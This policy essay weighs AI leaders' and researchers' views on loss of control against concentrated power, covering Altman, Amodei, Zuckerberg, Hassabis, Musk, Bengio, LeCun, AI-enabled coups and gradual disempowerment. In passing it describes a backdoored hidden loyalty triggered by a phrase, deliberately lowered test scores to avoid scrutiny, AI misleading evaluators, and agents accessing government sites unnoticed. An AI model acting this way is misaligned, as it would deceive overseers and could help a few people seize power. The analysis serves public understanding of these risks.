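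The argument is strong for dangers that show up early and do limited damage. A company that sees new kinds of fraud, for example, can improve its checks. The argument is much weaker for a model that behaves well until it has enough power to resist correction, or for a biological weapon, where a single failure might kill millions. Altman accepts this about pathogens and says society needs defences that work against any of them.

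Altman has not always ranked concentrated power so high among AI's dangers. In 2015 he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", according to Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts*. In a later interview with the broadcaster Tucker Carlson, transcribed by The Singju Post, he said he "used to worry a lot" about AI concentrating power in a few people or companies, but now expected AI to make people in general more capable. He warned that his view might change again. By July 2026 he worried less that AI would become too powerful than that a single company would control it, according to Politis' *Sam Altman Reveals His Biggest Fear About Artificial Intelligence*.

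### "A lot of liberty for safety"

In August 2026 Altman told the podcaster David Senra that his two worries were slightly in tension. He said some people are so nervous about the risks, and so keen to protect the world, that they conclude "We should trade off a lot of liberty for safety." Altman thought this reasoning could become a justification for seeking power (Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*).

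He also acted out what he called a caricature of their offer to the public. It begins "Dear peasants", according to The Next Web's *Sam Altman says AI still has not had its iPhone moment*, and promises a cure for cancer, material wealth and great entertainment. In return, the peasants stop complaining and let others make all the decisions about the future.

Altman didn't name anyone, but Wheatley thinks he almost certainly meant Amodei. A memo that OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, sent to staff in April makes that more likely. She wrote that Anthropic's message relied on fear, restriction and the notion that "a small group of elites should control AI". Platformer, whose columnist discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, quotes the memo. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the memo a caricature and said it encouraged tribalism when the companies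 urgently needed to cooperate on safety. Dresser's memo was about winning business customers, so the criticism of Anthropic had a commercial use four months before Altman gave a version of it on the podcast.

Altman's general warning is sound. People who believe they are saving the world can excuse a great deal, and OpenAI's founders had feared this of one another. But the warning doesn't fairly describe Amodei's proposals. Amodei had warned in January that overreacting to AI-enabled terrorism could lead to an autocratic surveillance state. His June plan limits the government's power to four risks and adds protections for citizens. Altman's criticism would better fit a company that keeps its strongest AI to itself to protect the public, as both Anthropic and OpenAI do to some extent.

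Altman also accepts, at least in principle, the trade he was mocking. In April he wrote that he could imagine periods when OpenAI would have to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience". He defines empowerment to include users' freedom to do as they like with AI. Amodei and Altman therefore disagree about how much freedom to give up and who should decide.

Amodei does not seem to have answered the remarks directly. But The Next Web notes that he had dismissed the "cure for cancer" pitch the week before, calling it a cliché that most people find deceptive. Altman himself had written in 2025 that AI might find a cure, given ten gigawatts of computing power.

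In November Altman restated both dangers on another podcast, *Figuring Out With Raj Shamani*, and added that people might hand control to AI deliberately as well as by accident. TechRadar's *'We can't get it back'* reports that he thought it "much better for the world" to have several AI efforts competing with slightly different approaches.

### Where they disagree

Neither Amodei nor Altman strictly ranks loss of control against concentrated power. Amodei discusses loss of control first. He says he probably worries more about governments and large companies seizing power than about terrorists using AI, but he doesn't say how a seizure of power compares with loss of control. Altman put concentrated power first in July and gave the two dangers equal weight in November. Their priorities are clearer from the risks they would accept. Amodei would give governments more power over AI companies,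 and give democracies a large lead over other countries, to make AI safer and keep China from dominating. Altman would make very capable AI available to far more people so that no one controls all of it.

Amodei and Altman also differ on whom to trust with the strongest systems. Amodei trusts nobody fully, and would leave them with companies and democratic governments under outside supervision. Altman wants everyone to have access eventually, with democratic processes making the key decisions. For now they differ less in practice, because each company decides who can use its best models and on what terms. Wheatley notes that OpenAI released two open-weight models in 2025 and that Anthropic has released none, but OpenAI's most powerful models remain closed.

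Amodei has the more definite proposal for the role of the state. Wheatley oversimplifies in writing that Altman disagrees with Amodei about regulation. Altman and Pachocki want an international organisation that would coordinate the leading AI efforts and could slow frontier development when necessary. This is more ambitious than Amodei's national testing system, but they do not say who would belong to the organisation or how it would enforce its decisions.

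Altman has also written that the democratic process must remain "more powerful than companies". Platformer compares this statement with OpenAI's lobbying. The company opposed SB 1047, a Californian bill on safety standards for frontier developers, and pressed the European Union to weaken its AI Act. It also backed an Illinois bill that would protect developers from liability for serious harm, provided they had not caused it intentionally or recklessly and had published safety reports. Companies are entitled to lobby, and people who took the risks seriously disagreed about SB 1047. Amodei himself had mixed feelings about it. But OpenAI's efforts to soften the rules that a democracy might impose on it make it harder to take Altman's deference to democracy at face value.

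The two men began with similar views on China. In 2024 Altman argued that democratic AI had a lead over authoritarian AI, and Fortune (2024) reports that he wanted the United States to set out export controls and rules on foreign investment. Neither *Our principles* nor *Built for broad benefit* mentions China. An international body that could slow all the leading developers would have to include the Chinese ones or persuade the others to slow down without them. Amodei doubts that such an agreement is possible. In January he saw no way to enforce a slowdown on authoritarian countries, but thought biological weapons might be one of the few subjects on which they would cooperate, because they too fear a massive bioterrorist attack.

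Amodei's alternative requires China to stay behind. Wheatley writes that Chinese companies have matched the best American models. Even if Wheatley overstates this, the lead that Amodei wants to use to proceed cautiously may be shorter than he hoped. Amodei could reply that copying a model's abilities isn't enough, because a country also needs the chips to run millions of copies, and he thinks China is several years behind in making them.

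### Does an alliance of democracies concentrate power?

In June Amodei proposed a coalition of democracies whose members would share chips and chip-making equipment, deny them to adversaries, coordinate safety rules and defend one another. Critics see this as nationalism presented as a defense of freedom. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, for example, points out that Amodei repeatedly describes AI development as a race between a democratic United States and an authoritarian China.

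Amodei's own comparison supports part of their case. He writes that a country three years behind in AI could be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. If the coalition kept a lead that large, countries outside it could not restrain it and would depend on its goodwill. Many of them would be poor countries that threaten nobody.

The closest he comes to a reply is to say that the coalition would be open to any country willing to meet its standards. It would start with like-minded democracies and ideally grow to include the whole world. Each member would keep its sovereignty but would have to reject AI-powered repression. He also argues against the obvious alternative, a balance between rival blocs. Such a balance might prevent conquest, but each bloc could still use AI to oppress its own people, who would have no comparable AI to help them resist.

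This is a fairly good answer to the charge of nationalism, since any country could in principle join, but a weaker answer to the charge of concentrated power. The United States, where most of the leading developers are based, would have the most influence over deciding whether an applicant meets the standards. Amodei warned in January that safeguards were already eroding in some democracies, but he doesn't say what the coalition would do if its strongest member broke the rules. Other members would have some leverage, because the most advanced chips depend on Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories, but using it would disrupt the whole coalition's chip supply. The plan would probably make a Chinese-led tyranny less likely, but it would rely heavily on American institutions.

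### Does OpenAI's size fit Altman's pluralism?

In the November podcast in which he praised competition, Altman also said that OpenAI had the most users, the best brand and the best "stack", from chips and data centres to models. TechRadar sees some tension between that ambition and his dislike of concentrated power.

He has replied to this concern several times. In September he said, "We do not want to be the only company," and added that it would be bad for global stability if OpenAI absorbed all the value (Axios, *Sam Altman's sobering siren*, 2026). In his April blog post he wrote that OpenAI wanted to be "a voice and a stakeholder" without having all the power, according to The Decoder. In November he said OpenAI wanted everybody else to succeed.

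A company can consistently want to lead a market and hope that it has competitors. But access to AI is different from control over it. A billion people could use ChatGPT every day while OpenAI alone decided what it would do, what it cost and who could have the strongest version. The Decoder criticized *Our principles* on related grounds, because it promises wide access but does not present competing providers as the alternative to concentration. Altman has since explicitly endorsed competition, so that part of the criticism no longer holds, but he has not offered users a way to overrule OpenAI.

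Competition also may not last. Altman and Pachocki expect that AI systems could be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028. If that lets the leading company improve its models faster than anyone else, the others could fall behind even if Altman wants them to do well. The international body he supports could slow development for safety reasons, but he has not proposed a rule to stop a leading company from extending its lead.

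In *Introducing Intelligence Age*, Ball (2026) opens OpenAI's new policy blog with James Madison's question about whether "parchment barriers" are enough to restrain people who seek power. Dean Ball leads the company's Strategic Futures team but was writing in a personal capacity. Madison's doubt also applies to corporate principles, especially when the company that wrote them can revise them.

Even lasting competition would do less to prevent loss of control than to prevent concentrated power. Several AI systems might watch one another, as people and institutions do, but Amodei objects that developers use similar training methods, so their systems could fail in similar ways, and that the world may end up relying on very few base models. Altman's "slightly different approaches" would help only if they differed enough that one company's model was likely to detect problems that another's had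 missed.

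## How do other company heads and leading researchers weigh them?

Altman treats competition between AI systems as one safeguard among several, while Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, considers it the basis of safety. He set out the argument in Meta's August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*.

### Zuckerberg on the balance of power

Zuckerberg thinks no single superintelligence could be good for everybody, because people want incompatible things and the system would have to favour some of them. He prefers a balance of power in which people, companies and governments with competing interests check one another. Everyone would have a personal AI agent that pursued its owner's goals instead of Meta's. He considers it most dangerous for a company to train powerful models and keep them to itself, however responsible its reasons sound.

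He asks readers to imagine that only one person had a superintelligent lawyer. That person would win cases they deserved to lose, but if everyone had such a lawyer, the courts would be fairer than they are now. He expects the same of cybersecurity, where widely available AI would help people repair their systems.

The lawyer example works because both sides argue before a judge and neither can win by striking first, whereas a hacker needs only one weakness that the defender has missed. Zuckerberg says biological risk calls for "additional humility". He notes that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done so. He would change his approach if harmful examples emerged, but the first one could be an epidemic.

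His answer to loss of control is similar. He reasons that people won't give sensitive tasks to an agent that acts against them, so developers will have solved alignment by the time billions of people use and scrutinise agents for such tasks. But people could widely use and trust agents that aren't aligned, because AI systems can learn to be convincing without being right, as the experiment with human evaluators showed. Platformer objects that Zuckerberg worries about someone else monopolising AI even though recent incidents have made control a practical problem.

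Zuckerberg himself describes the case that most threatens his theory. A self-improving system might get 100 times as much intelligence out of each gigawatt, he writes, and could outmatch everyone else combined while using a fraction of the world's computing power. On his figure, a system with a share *s* of that power pulls ahead when 100*s* exceeds 1 − *s*, which means any share above 1/101, or just under 1%. Zuckerberg wants developers to let people direct the "significant majority" of computing power and to spend only enough on self-improvement to stay competitive. But a company with a tenth of the world's computing power could reserve 90% of it for customers and still exceed that threshold with the rest.

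The calculation assumes that nobody else makes the same gains. Zuckerberg suggests that several companies might develop self-improving AI at about the same time, which would help, but he admits that nobody can count on the resulting systems being benevolent.

In September Mark Zuckerberg rejected a coordinated slowdown. *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* (Mathur, 2026) reports his reasons, which were that users will avoid misaligned agents and that companies are liable for the harm their systems cause. He said Meta had delayed its Muse agent for several months to work on safety and security, without asking anyone else to wait. Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, took a similar view. *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes him as saying that companies should pause if a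 product is unsafe and otherwise "run as fast as they can".

The Muse delay is an example of unilateral restraint, if Zuckerberg describes it accurately. His August essay suggests why such examples may be rare. In it, he called even a two-month lead "incredibly valuable" and warned that delaying American releases by a month could endanger the country's leadership. A company that believes this has a strong reason not to delay a release by several months for safety.

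Customers also punish only the harms they notice and dislike. If an agent breaks into a stranger's computer while doing its job well, its owner may be satisfied. Meta's own history also gives reason for doubt. The Express Tribune's *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026) notes that in August the company agreed to pay about $18 billion to settle claims that it had misled consumers about its platforms' potential harm to children and teenagers. Liability did cost Meta a great deal, but only after the products had long been in use.

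In August, Zuckerberg wrote that companies should "coordinate and adjust" if a self-improving system showed any sign of harmful behaviour. He and Amodei therefore disagree partly over whether the warning signs have already appeared.

To limit his own power, Zuckerberg is giving Meta's independent directors authority to approve the safety criteria for new models and check each release against them. This is a stronger limit than a promise, but he controls most of Meta's votes, so the directors who are supposed to overrule him need his support to keep their seats.

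Open-weight models are the strongest part of Zuckerberg's case, because someone who has downloaded a model can keep using it after its developer changes the terms, which a ChatGPT user cannot do. Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, agrees that open AI matters but says only Meta would benefit if everyone used Meta's systems (Chan and Ortutay, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*). The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues from the experience of South-East Asia that affordable AI on a personal device is not enough to empower people, because access also depends on material conditions and institutions.

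### Hassabis and Musk on who should inspect models

Demis Hassabis, co-founder and head of Google DeepMind, expects AGI within a few years. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published in July 2026, he writes that a commercial and geopolitical race is pushing AI forward faster than researchers can understand it. He worries about cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats, and losing control of systems that improve themselves. He says little about concentrated power, except that he hopes everyone will have access to AI and benefit from it.

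He wants the United States to create a standards body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under federal oversight. AI companies would provide most of its funding. The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers.

The body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as "Frontier-class". At first, developers would voluntarily submit such models up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, all such models, including foreign and open-weight ones, would have to pass them before being deployed in the American market. Models below the thresholds would be exempt. Testers would look for dangerous knowledge of hacking and biology, attempts to get around safeguards, and signs of deception. Eventually the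 body would write its own secret tests so that developers could not train their models to pass them.

Amodei would use the amount of computing power to decide which models need testing. Measured capability is a more direct criterion, but it relies on models performing at their full ability, and a developer that wanted to avoid scrutiny could hold a model's scores down. Hassabis hopes that the prestige of being a "Frontier Lab" would discourage this. Thirty days is enough time to find a serious problem but may not be enough to fix it.

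Hassabis adds that the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers "if deemed necessary", without saying who would decide. It could be the board, the federal government or the companies that pay for the body, and they have very different reasons to slow down or keep going. A similar problem arose in June, when AI executives offered to share oversight with the governments of the G7, a group of large democratic economies. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommended that governments and civil society help set the standards. Hassabis's plan would benefit from the same change.

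Hassabis's rivals Altman and Microsoft's Satya Nadella both praised his idea for an AI standards body, according to Peers in *Hassabis’ AI Standards Idea Gets Support*. SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body* (2026) reports that he had discussed it with the White House, European officials and competing developers, and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year.

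Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX, would leave inspection to competing companies. In a July interview with *The Economist*, he proposed that the leading developers hold a call every few weeks and give one another a week or two of early access to new models. The government would step in only if a company ignored a problem that others had flagged. Musk argued that officials without deep technical knowledge would struggle to judge whether a model was fit for release (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*).

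Competitors have the skill to find faults in a model and a motive to report them, but they also have motives to exaggerate faults, copy what they see, or go easy on a rival that will soon review their own model. Musk's plan would be new. Six large companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, already share information about threats through the Frontier Model Forum, but they don't show one another unreleased models, and xAI isn't a member.

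A two-week inspection might catch a model that helps hackers, but it would do little to prevent the loss of control that Musk forecasts. According to *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), a summary of the same interview, he expects AI to exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years and thinks people will no longer be in control in ten. He may regard this as unavoidable, since he also predicts an age of "amazing abundance". In September he nevertheless backed Amodei's call for pacing. Legum (2026), in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, quotes him as saying that when many people at Anthropic and OpenAI call their models very dangerous, "we should believe them".

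### Microsoft's case for subordinate AI

Mustafa Suleyman co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis and became head of Microsoft's AI division in 2024. In his 2023 book *The Coming Wave*, he described a dilemma much like Altman's. He argued that powerful technology could lead to catastrophe if nobody contains it, and that the surveillance needed to contain it could lead to tyranny.

His essay *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025) proposes to escape the dilemma by limiting what developers build. He wants AI that surpasses people at particular problems, such as diagnosing disease or designing cleaner energy, but has limited autonomy and always serves people. Nadella has presented a milder version of this idea to customers, describing AI as scaffolding for human abilities instead of a substitute for them.

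A medical system that cannot act outside its field has fewer ways to escape control than a general agent with access to the internet. But a general agent can do more jobs, and a customer who wants to save on staff will prefer a system that needs less supervision. Under Suleyman's limits, Microsoft would have to give up some of that business or persuade its competitors to accept the same limits. Keeping AI subordinate also does little about concentrated power, since obedient AI serves whoever operates it, and Microsoft's largest customers are companies and governments.

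### Hinton, Bengio and LeCun

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for the research on neural networks that made today's models possible. Hinton and Bengio now consider loss of control a serious danger, while LeCun thinks the systems the industry is building are not the kind that could cause it.

Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks. He accepts the argument about power-seeking that Amodei finds plausible but unproven, and adds that there are very few cases in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one. One is a baby controlling its mother, which happens because she cares about it, and in 2025 he suggested that developers try to give AI something like maternal instincts. He has put the chance of an AI takeover at 10 to 20%. This is a judgement, as there is no record of similar events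 from which to calculate a better figure.

Bengio thinks the danger comes from combining intelligence with agency, the ability to pursue goals in the world. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which he co-wrote, proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain observations and estimate probabilities but have no goals of its own. It could guard a more conventional agent by estimating the probability of harm before each action and blocking the action if that probability was too high. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop the idea.

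The guard would have to be good enough to foresee what a very capable agent might do, and developers would have to use it even when it slowed their products down. A system that understands the world that well would also be valuable to anyone seeking power. Bengio addressed this second problem in 2023, when he argued for a network of non-profit laboratories under multilateral oversight, so that no single government or company would control the research. He and Hinton went much further than pacing in October 2025, when they signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it.

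LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, when he left to start a company that builds a different kind of AI. He doubts that language models will reach human-level intelligence, because they learn mainly from text and have a poor grasp of the physical world. He estimates that a four-year-old has taken in about as much data through the eyes as the largest models get from text. He also argues that errors accumulate. If each *token* (a word or part of one) has an independent probability *e* of making the answer wrong, an answer of *n* tokens stays correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. At an error rate of 0.1%, a 1,000-token answer would stay correct only about 37% of the time.

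The argument is weakest in assuming that errors are independent, because a model can notice a mistake and correct it. Recent systems have also completed longer tasks than we would expect if the argument were right. Business Standard cites OpenAI's claim that its agents can complete some research tasks that would take a skilled person several days. LeCun's point about the physical world is harder to dismiss, but an AI system doesn't need human-level understanding of everything to do serious damage, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

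His argument about power doesn't depend on his forecast. In October 2023 he accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of spreading fear that would lead to restrictions on open research on AI. He wrote that if they succeeded, a small number of companies would control AI, which he called a catastrophe. Hinton opposes releasing open-weight models and has compared it to selling nuclear weapons in a shop. Much of this disagreement is about whether such models could soon be that dangerous.

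### AI Now on the power companies already have

The AI Now Institute, a New York research organisation, thinks the debate about future superintelligence distracts from the present. In *Artificial Power* (2025), it argues that a few technology companies already have too much influence, through their hold on data, cloud computing and AI chips. People often encounter AI because an employer, landlord or public agency uses it on them, and they can't switch to a competitor. AI Now also argues that the promise of AGI helps companies attract public money and excuse the harm they do while pursuing it.

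AI Now wants stronger competition and privacy law, firm limits on harmful uses, and more power for workers to decide how AI affects their jobs. These remedies don't require anyone to forecast when AGI will arrive, and courts and regulators already know how to apply some of them. They could also reduce the commercial pressure on safety if they gave the largest companies less control over how fast the industry moves. But breaking up a dominant company might produce two that race each other, and neither would necessarily be better at controlling its models. AI Now's evidence is most useful for challenging the assumption that a safe model also serves the public.

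### The resignations of 2026

Some employees decided they could no longer justify helping build frontier AI. Jacob Coxon, a scientist at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and warned that the company and its competitors were racing to build systems they "may not be able to control", according to Business Standard. He accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Jon Benton, who left Anthropic shortly before him, said AI companies were "underinvesting in safety".

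Earlier departures from OpenAI had more to do with power and money. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher, left in February as the company began to test advertising in ChatGPT. She feared that advertising would give OpenAI an incentive to manipulate people who had told the chatbot intimate things. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, left in March over its agreement with the Pentagon. She objected that the company had not thought carefully enough about surveillance of Americans without court oversight or about weapons that kill without human authorisation.

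Employees know things about their companies that outsiders don't, and giving up such a job is a sacrifice. The resignations of Coxon and Benton are particularly awkward for Anthropic, whose founders believed that a company created for safety would behave better at the frontier. But the resignations don't prove that Anthropic has behaved worse than its rivals. Many colleagues with the same information stayed, and an employee who resigns may be a better judge of a company's culture than of how likely a disaster is.

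Legum thinks Coxon's resignation partly inspired Amodei's essay on pacing, which appeared days later. Zvi writes in *AI #195* that in November, as Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, Coxon pledged to donate his equity.

### Remedies and interests

The table includes Amodei and Altman for comparison.

| Speaker | Main danger | Preferred remedy | Who would hold the power | Commercial interest |
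|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | AI beyond control; autocracies that lead in AI | Pacing, outside tests, power to block releases | Democratic governments and the leading companies | Anthropic sells itself as the safe choice; export controls handicap Chinese rivals |
| Altman | Loss of control and concentrated power equally | Wide access, pacing, an international body | Companies that grant access; a body yet to be defined | OpenAI sells the access |
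| Hassabis | Capability that outruns understanding | Standards body with tests before release | An industry-funded board under federal oversight | Google can afford to comply and would help to write the tests |
| Musk | Loss of control | Review by competitors | The leading developers | xAI would see rivals' models early and face less regulation |
| Zuckerberg | Superintelligence in a few hands | Personal agents, open models, no joint slowdown | Users, and the companies that run their agents | Meta wants billions of users and has trailed rivals that sell closed models |
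| Suleyman and Nadella | AI that escapes or replaces people | AI with limited autonomy | Whoever operates the AI | Microsoft sells AI assistants to employers |
| Hinton | Loss of control | No superintelligence until it is safe | Governments that enforce the ban | Runs no AI company |
| Bengio | Loss of control, then concentrated power | AI without goals; the same ban | Governments and non-profit laboratories | LawZero needs funding for this research |
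| LeCun | A few companies controlling AI | Open research, new kinds of AI | Anyone able to run and alter a model | His company is developing an alternative to language models |
| AI Now | Existing market power | Competition law, privacy law, workers' rights | Regulators, courts and workers | Sells no AI |

Every executive in the table favours a remedy that his own company could accept, and most would gain from the one they favour. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) observes that the people lobbying hardest for regulation are those with the most to lose from a slowdown. But these interests don't make the executives' arguments wrong. Zuckerberg could be right that secret models are dangerous even though Meta benefits from his saying so, and readers can check his reasoning about self-improvement without knowing his motives.

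Interests matter more when readers have to take a speaker's word for something. Outsiders can't easily tell whether Meta delayed Muse because it was unsafe or because it wasn't ready to sell. The table doesn't show which explanation is right, or whether an executive is cynical or sincerely believes what is good for his company. Actions that go against a company's interests are better evidence. In September, Legum doubted the executives' sincerity partly because he saw no substantive sign that Anthropic was restraining its models. Anthropic has since postponed pretraining its next model by six weeks, which weakens his objection, though the sacrifice is modest.

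## How could AI put power in a few hands, and do the remedies conflict?

Most of these remedies leave somebody in charge of very capable AI, and the danger depends on what that person could do with it. Power is already unequal, but nobody is close to ruling everyone. *Extreme power concentration*, an overview from the career advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, points out that no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns as much as 1%. So far, anyone who wanted much more than that has needed the help of many other people.

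### Seizing power with fewer helpers

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways AI could reduce the number of people whose cooperation a ruler needs. AI systems could do those people's work, AI systems could have hidden loyalties, or a small group could have sole access to the strongest models.

A president who wants to stay in office after losing an election needs soldiers to surround the parliament, officials to ignore the courts and engineers to shut down the phone network. Any of them can refuse, and each is more likely to refuse if they expect the others to. Dean Ball, in *These Parchment Barriers*, writes that political power has always depended on such cooperation, and on taxes that people are willing to pay. He thinks machines may soon be able to replace the soldiers and much of the bureaucracy, while data centres provide the revenue.

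AI could also weaken employees' check on a company's leaders. OpenAI's employees reversed the board's dismissal of Altman in 2023 by threatening to leave, and they would have had far less leverage if models had been doing most of the research. But before a ruler could replace an army with AI, the government would have to buy the weapons and install the software. That takes years and happens partly in public, so an attentive legislature could set limits in time.

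A hidden loyalty requires less hardware. Someone with access to a model's training adds examples that teach it to serve one person in certain circumstances, such as after receiving a particular phrase, and to behave normally otherwise. Testers who don't know the phrase see an ordinary model. If the company uses that model to help train the next one, the loyalty may carry over without further work by the person who planted it. Armies and ministries that buy the later models would then install the hidden loyalty along with them.

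Exclusive access matters most if AI speeds up AI research. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of one another, but she thinks the leader could gain unprecedented power if AI research accelerated sharply. Suppose the leader is three months ahead when its models make research ten times faster. A rival reaches the same point three months later, but by then the leader has made what used to be 30 months of progress. A shortage of chips or slow experiments could keep the acceleration well below tenfold.

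Cotra also expects countries to need AI to defend themselves against other AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals in cars. Governments would then depend on the supplier of the best systems, even if they distrusted it.

A single plot could combine all three methods. A chief executive with private access to the newest model could ask it to plant a loyalty to the executive in the version the company sells to the armed forces. Very few people would have to know. The loyalty would matter little until the armed forces had replaced most of their soldiers with AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, thinks that whoever controlled an "army of superintelligences" could control the country one way or another, as Burg and Jekielek (2026) report in *The Few Dominating AI Could Wield Insane Concentration Of Power, Researcher Warns*.

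In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought described how power could become concentrated without a coup. In her scenario, elections continue and the candidate who offers the best material benefits wins. People accept this because they are getting rich, while a handful of oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what everyone else believes. Qureshi, who interviewed her, quotes her doubt that checks and balances which evolved over centuries, at human speed, would still work against people with vast AI workforces. Such people could carry out a plan before a court had time to hear a case against it.

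### Institutions that stop needing people

The oligarchs Hadshar describes act deliberately, but *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains how people could lose their influence without anyone planning it.

Kulveit and colleagues start with why institutions serve people. People have some deliberate control over institutions, through voting, striking or choosing what to buy. But institutions also need people to function, and the researchers think this dependence may do more to keep institutions serving people.

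Consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP in the United States, and for more than a century about 60% of GDP has gone to pay for labour. Firms pay people because they need their work, and make what people want because people have money to spend. If AI does the work more cheaply, wages fall and firms have less reason to care what their former workers want. Employers and students also stop investing in skills they expect AI to take over, which leaves fewer people able to do the work and makes AI harder to avoid.

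Governments similarly educate their citizens and grant them rights partly because they need productive taxpayers and willing soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues compare states in a future AI economy with states that live on oil revenue, whose rulers depend less on their citizens and can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army. AI police would also be less likely than human officers to refuse an order. If AI drafted and interpreted the laws, citizens might need its help to understand their rights.

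People might stay comfortable but decide less and less, which Kulveit and colleagues call *relative* disempowerment. In *absolute* disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to afford necessities. Either could happen even if each AI system did what its operator asked, so aligning the individual systems would not be enough to prevent these outcomes.

One remedy is to tax AI companies and pay everybody an income. Kulveit and colleagues support such taxes but warn that they shift the burden from the economy to the state. Citizens would depend on the government for income instead of funding it, which would give it leverage over them. Kulveit and colleagues also propose mandatory human oversight of critical decisions and limits on the assets that AI systems may own. They consider these measures stopgaps, because they cost money and give companies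 a reason to get around them. A country that adopted them while others did not might fall behind, leaving the strongest economies in the places where people have the least influence.

The comparison with oil states also gives some reason for hope. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Most pensioners do no paid work, yet politicians court them because they vote. So rights can outlast the need that helped produce them. But Norway still needs Norwegians to staff its hospitals and army, and people still count pensioners' votes, so we can't infer much from either example about a government that needs nobody.

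*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people lose influence. This is a strong assumption, because mass unemployment could bring down governments, or voters could elect one that restricts AI, before people had lost the power to do either. The gradual scenarios are more convincing as a description of existing pressures than as a forecast of where those pressures lead.

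### Estimates of the danger

*Paths to extreme power concentration*, a November post by the pseudonymous author nonplus (2026), tries to quantify the ways a small group could take over. It estimates a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future.

That figure assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. Anyone who doubts either assumption has to lower the figure. If superintelligence has an 80% chance of arriving this century, and developers then have a 60% chance of solving alignment, the contribution to the total risk is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.23, or about 11%. This calculation leaves out cases in which a few people seize power with AI they don't fully control.

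The numbers are one person's judgements. Some are gut estimates and others come from a simple model based on more detailed gut estimates, and nonplus says the ranges are wide. Dividing a scenario into steps helps readers find the step they disagree with, but it doesn't provide evidence about any of them. Small changes to the estimates can also change the result a lot. If a scenario needs five steps, raising the chance of each from 70% to 80% raises the chance of the whole scenario from about 17% to about 33%. Forethought, where Hadshar works, published the post in its newsletter, so the post isn't an independent check on her work.

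The comparison between routes is more useful than the total. More than half of the risk involves a head of government. The largest routes are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI and an elected leader allying with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only a company's leader add up to about 8%, roughly a third of the total.

nonplus argues that most of the risk comes from governments, because a company would first have to overcome the state it operates in, where officials could notice its growing power and intervene. A head of government doesn't face that obstacle. Amodei ranks AI companies last among the possible culprits for similar reasons, but he also treats democratic governments as the natural check on them, which fits badly with nonplus's argument. If a power grab in a democracy would most likely involve a government and a company working together, neither can be relied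 on to expose the other.

The 8% may be too low if governments see less than nonplus expects. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, recounts that OpenAI admitted in September that its agents had accessed websites of the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission months earlier, which OpenAI had not noticed at the time. Officials who depend on a company to tell them about an accident like that would probably find it hard to detect something the company wanted to hide.

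Other estimates cover different outcomes. The anonymous forum post *Concentration risk is probably more important than alignment* gives a chance of more than 50% that the present course leads to stable autocracy, though its author expects to be wrong in specific ways. That outcome would include a world of many autocracies, even if no group of fewer than 25 people controlled everything. Paul Christiano, a member of the OpenAI Foundation's board, thinks the chance of an AI takeover would be roughly 50% if developers built AI as fast as they could, according to the introduction to Christiano (2026), *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*. Because nonplus assumes that alignment works and Christiano's main fear is that it won't, comparing 23% with 50% doesn't show which danger is greater.

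### Obedient AI and human takeovers

Solving alignment could make it easier for people to seize power. A general who suspects that his autonomous weapons have aims of their own takes a huge risk by sending them to seize the capital. Reliable alignment would let him trust them, just as it would let a hospital trust AI to plan treatments. *Extreme power concentration*, a post on LessWrong, argues that aligned AI could support states more stable and more totalitarian than any in history.

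Less reliable AI would not necessarily make the world safer, because a reckless leader might attempt a coup with AI that he only believes he controls. According to a comment under *AI-Enabled Coups*, the plotters would have to trust the AI to seize power and could not easily use people to keep it in check at the same time. This would make it very easy for a misaligned system to take power for itself. A coup can therefore lead to loss of control, so preventing coups helps against both dangers.

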